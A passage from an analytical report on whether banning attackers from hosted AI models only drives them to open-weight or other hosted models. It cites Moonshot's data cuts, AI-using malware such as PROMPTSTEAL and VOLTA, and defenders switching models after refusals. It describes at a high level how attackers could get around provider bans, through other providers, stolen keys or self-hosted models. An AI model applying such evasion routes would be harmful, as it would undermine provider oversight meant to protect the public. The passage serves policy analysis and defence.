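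The removal lowered the share of tasks that the model solved from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate. But the earlier Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3%, so the new model still gained about 48 percentage points, compared with 57 without the cuts. Moonshot also measured DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, at 85.7%, so an attacker could use that one instead.

Moonshot's decision probably made the model somewhat less useful for attacks without making it much worse at ordinary programming. On a test of coding agents, the model scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. But if one developer leaves the material out and its rivals don't, attackers lose very little.

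### Whether anyone has moved after a cut-off

There appears to be no public report of a group moving to another source because it lost access to a hosted model. VOLTA's developer prepared for refusals, and the operators Symantec described had a reason to avoid bans, but neither case shows a move after a provider acted. Google's account of PROMPTFLUX and Microsoft's account of SesameOp don't cover what the attackers did after losing access.

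Defenders made the best-documented switch from hosted to open-weight models. Hugging Face's staff used an open-weight model to analyse the July 2026 break-in after hosted models refused to help. They finished within hours, so the switch can be quick, although many criminals lack their expertise and hardware.

An attacker who loses access could easily move to another provider without anyone reporting it. The old provider no longer receives the attacker's requests, and the new one may not know about the ban. To document a move, a researcher would need versions of the same malware from before and after the cut-off that use models from different sources, as well as the date the provider acted, which providers rarely publish.

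The same problem weakens AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument about GLM-5.3. Blanco reports that Lambert found no serious attacks publicly attributed to the model by 6 October 2026, more than a month after its release, and that he thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. His finding is a reasonable reply to anyone who expected immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and when attackers host a model themselves, no provider has records that could connect it to an attack.

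### What a move costs

The argument that cutting access only moves attackers elsewhere is strongest for malware like PROMPTSTEAL, which needs only simple answers and already uses an open-weight model. APT28, the group behind it, has the skill to run that model itself or do without one. eNom's experience with fake pharmacies also supports this argument, since the criminals moved to other registrars.

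Attackers have kept using hosted models even though free ones are available, presumably because hosted models are better, cheaper for occasional use or less conspicuous. An attacker forced off hosted models loses at least one of these advantages. The booters that returned after the FBI seized their domains also moved successfully, but most of their visitors didn't follow them.

How hard it is to move also depends on who has to do it. If VOLTA's developer finds a new source for its model, every customer gets it in the next version, so switching takes each criminal little effort. Someone with little technical skill who depends on a single chatbot account may have a much harder time replacing it.

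Most attackers who lose access would probably try another hosted provider or a stolen key before renting servers or trying to fit a model into their malware. An AI company would then still receive their prompts, and a warning from the first provider could help that company find the attackers.
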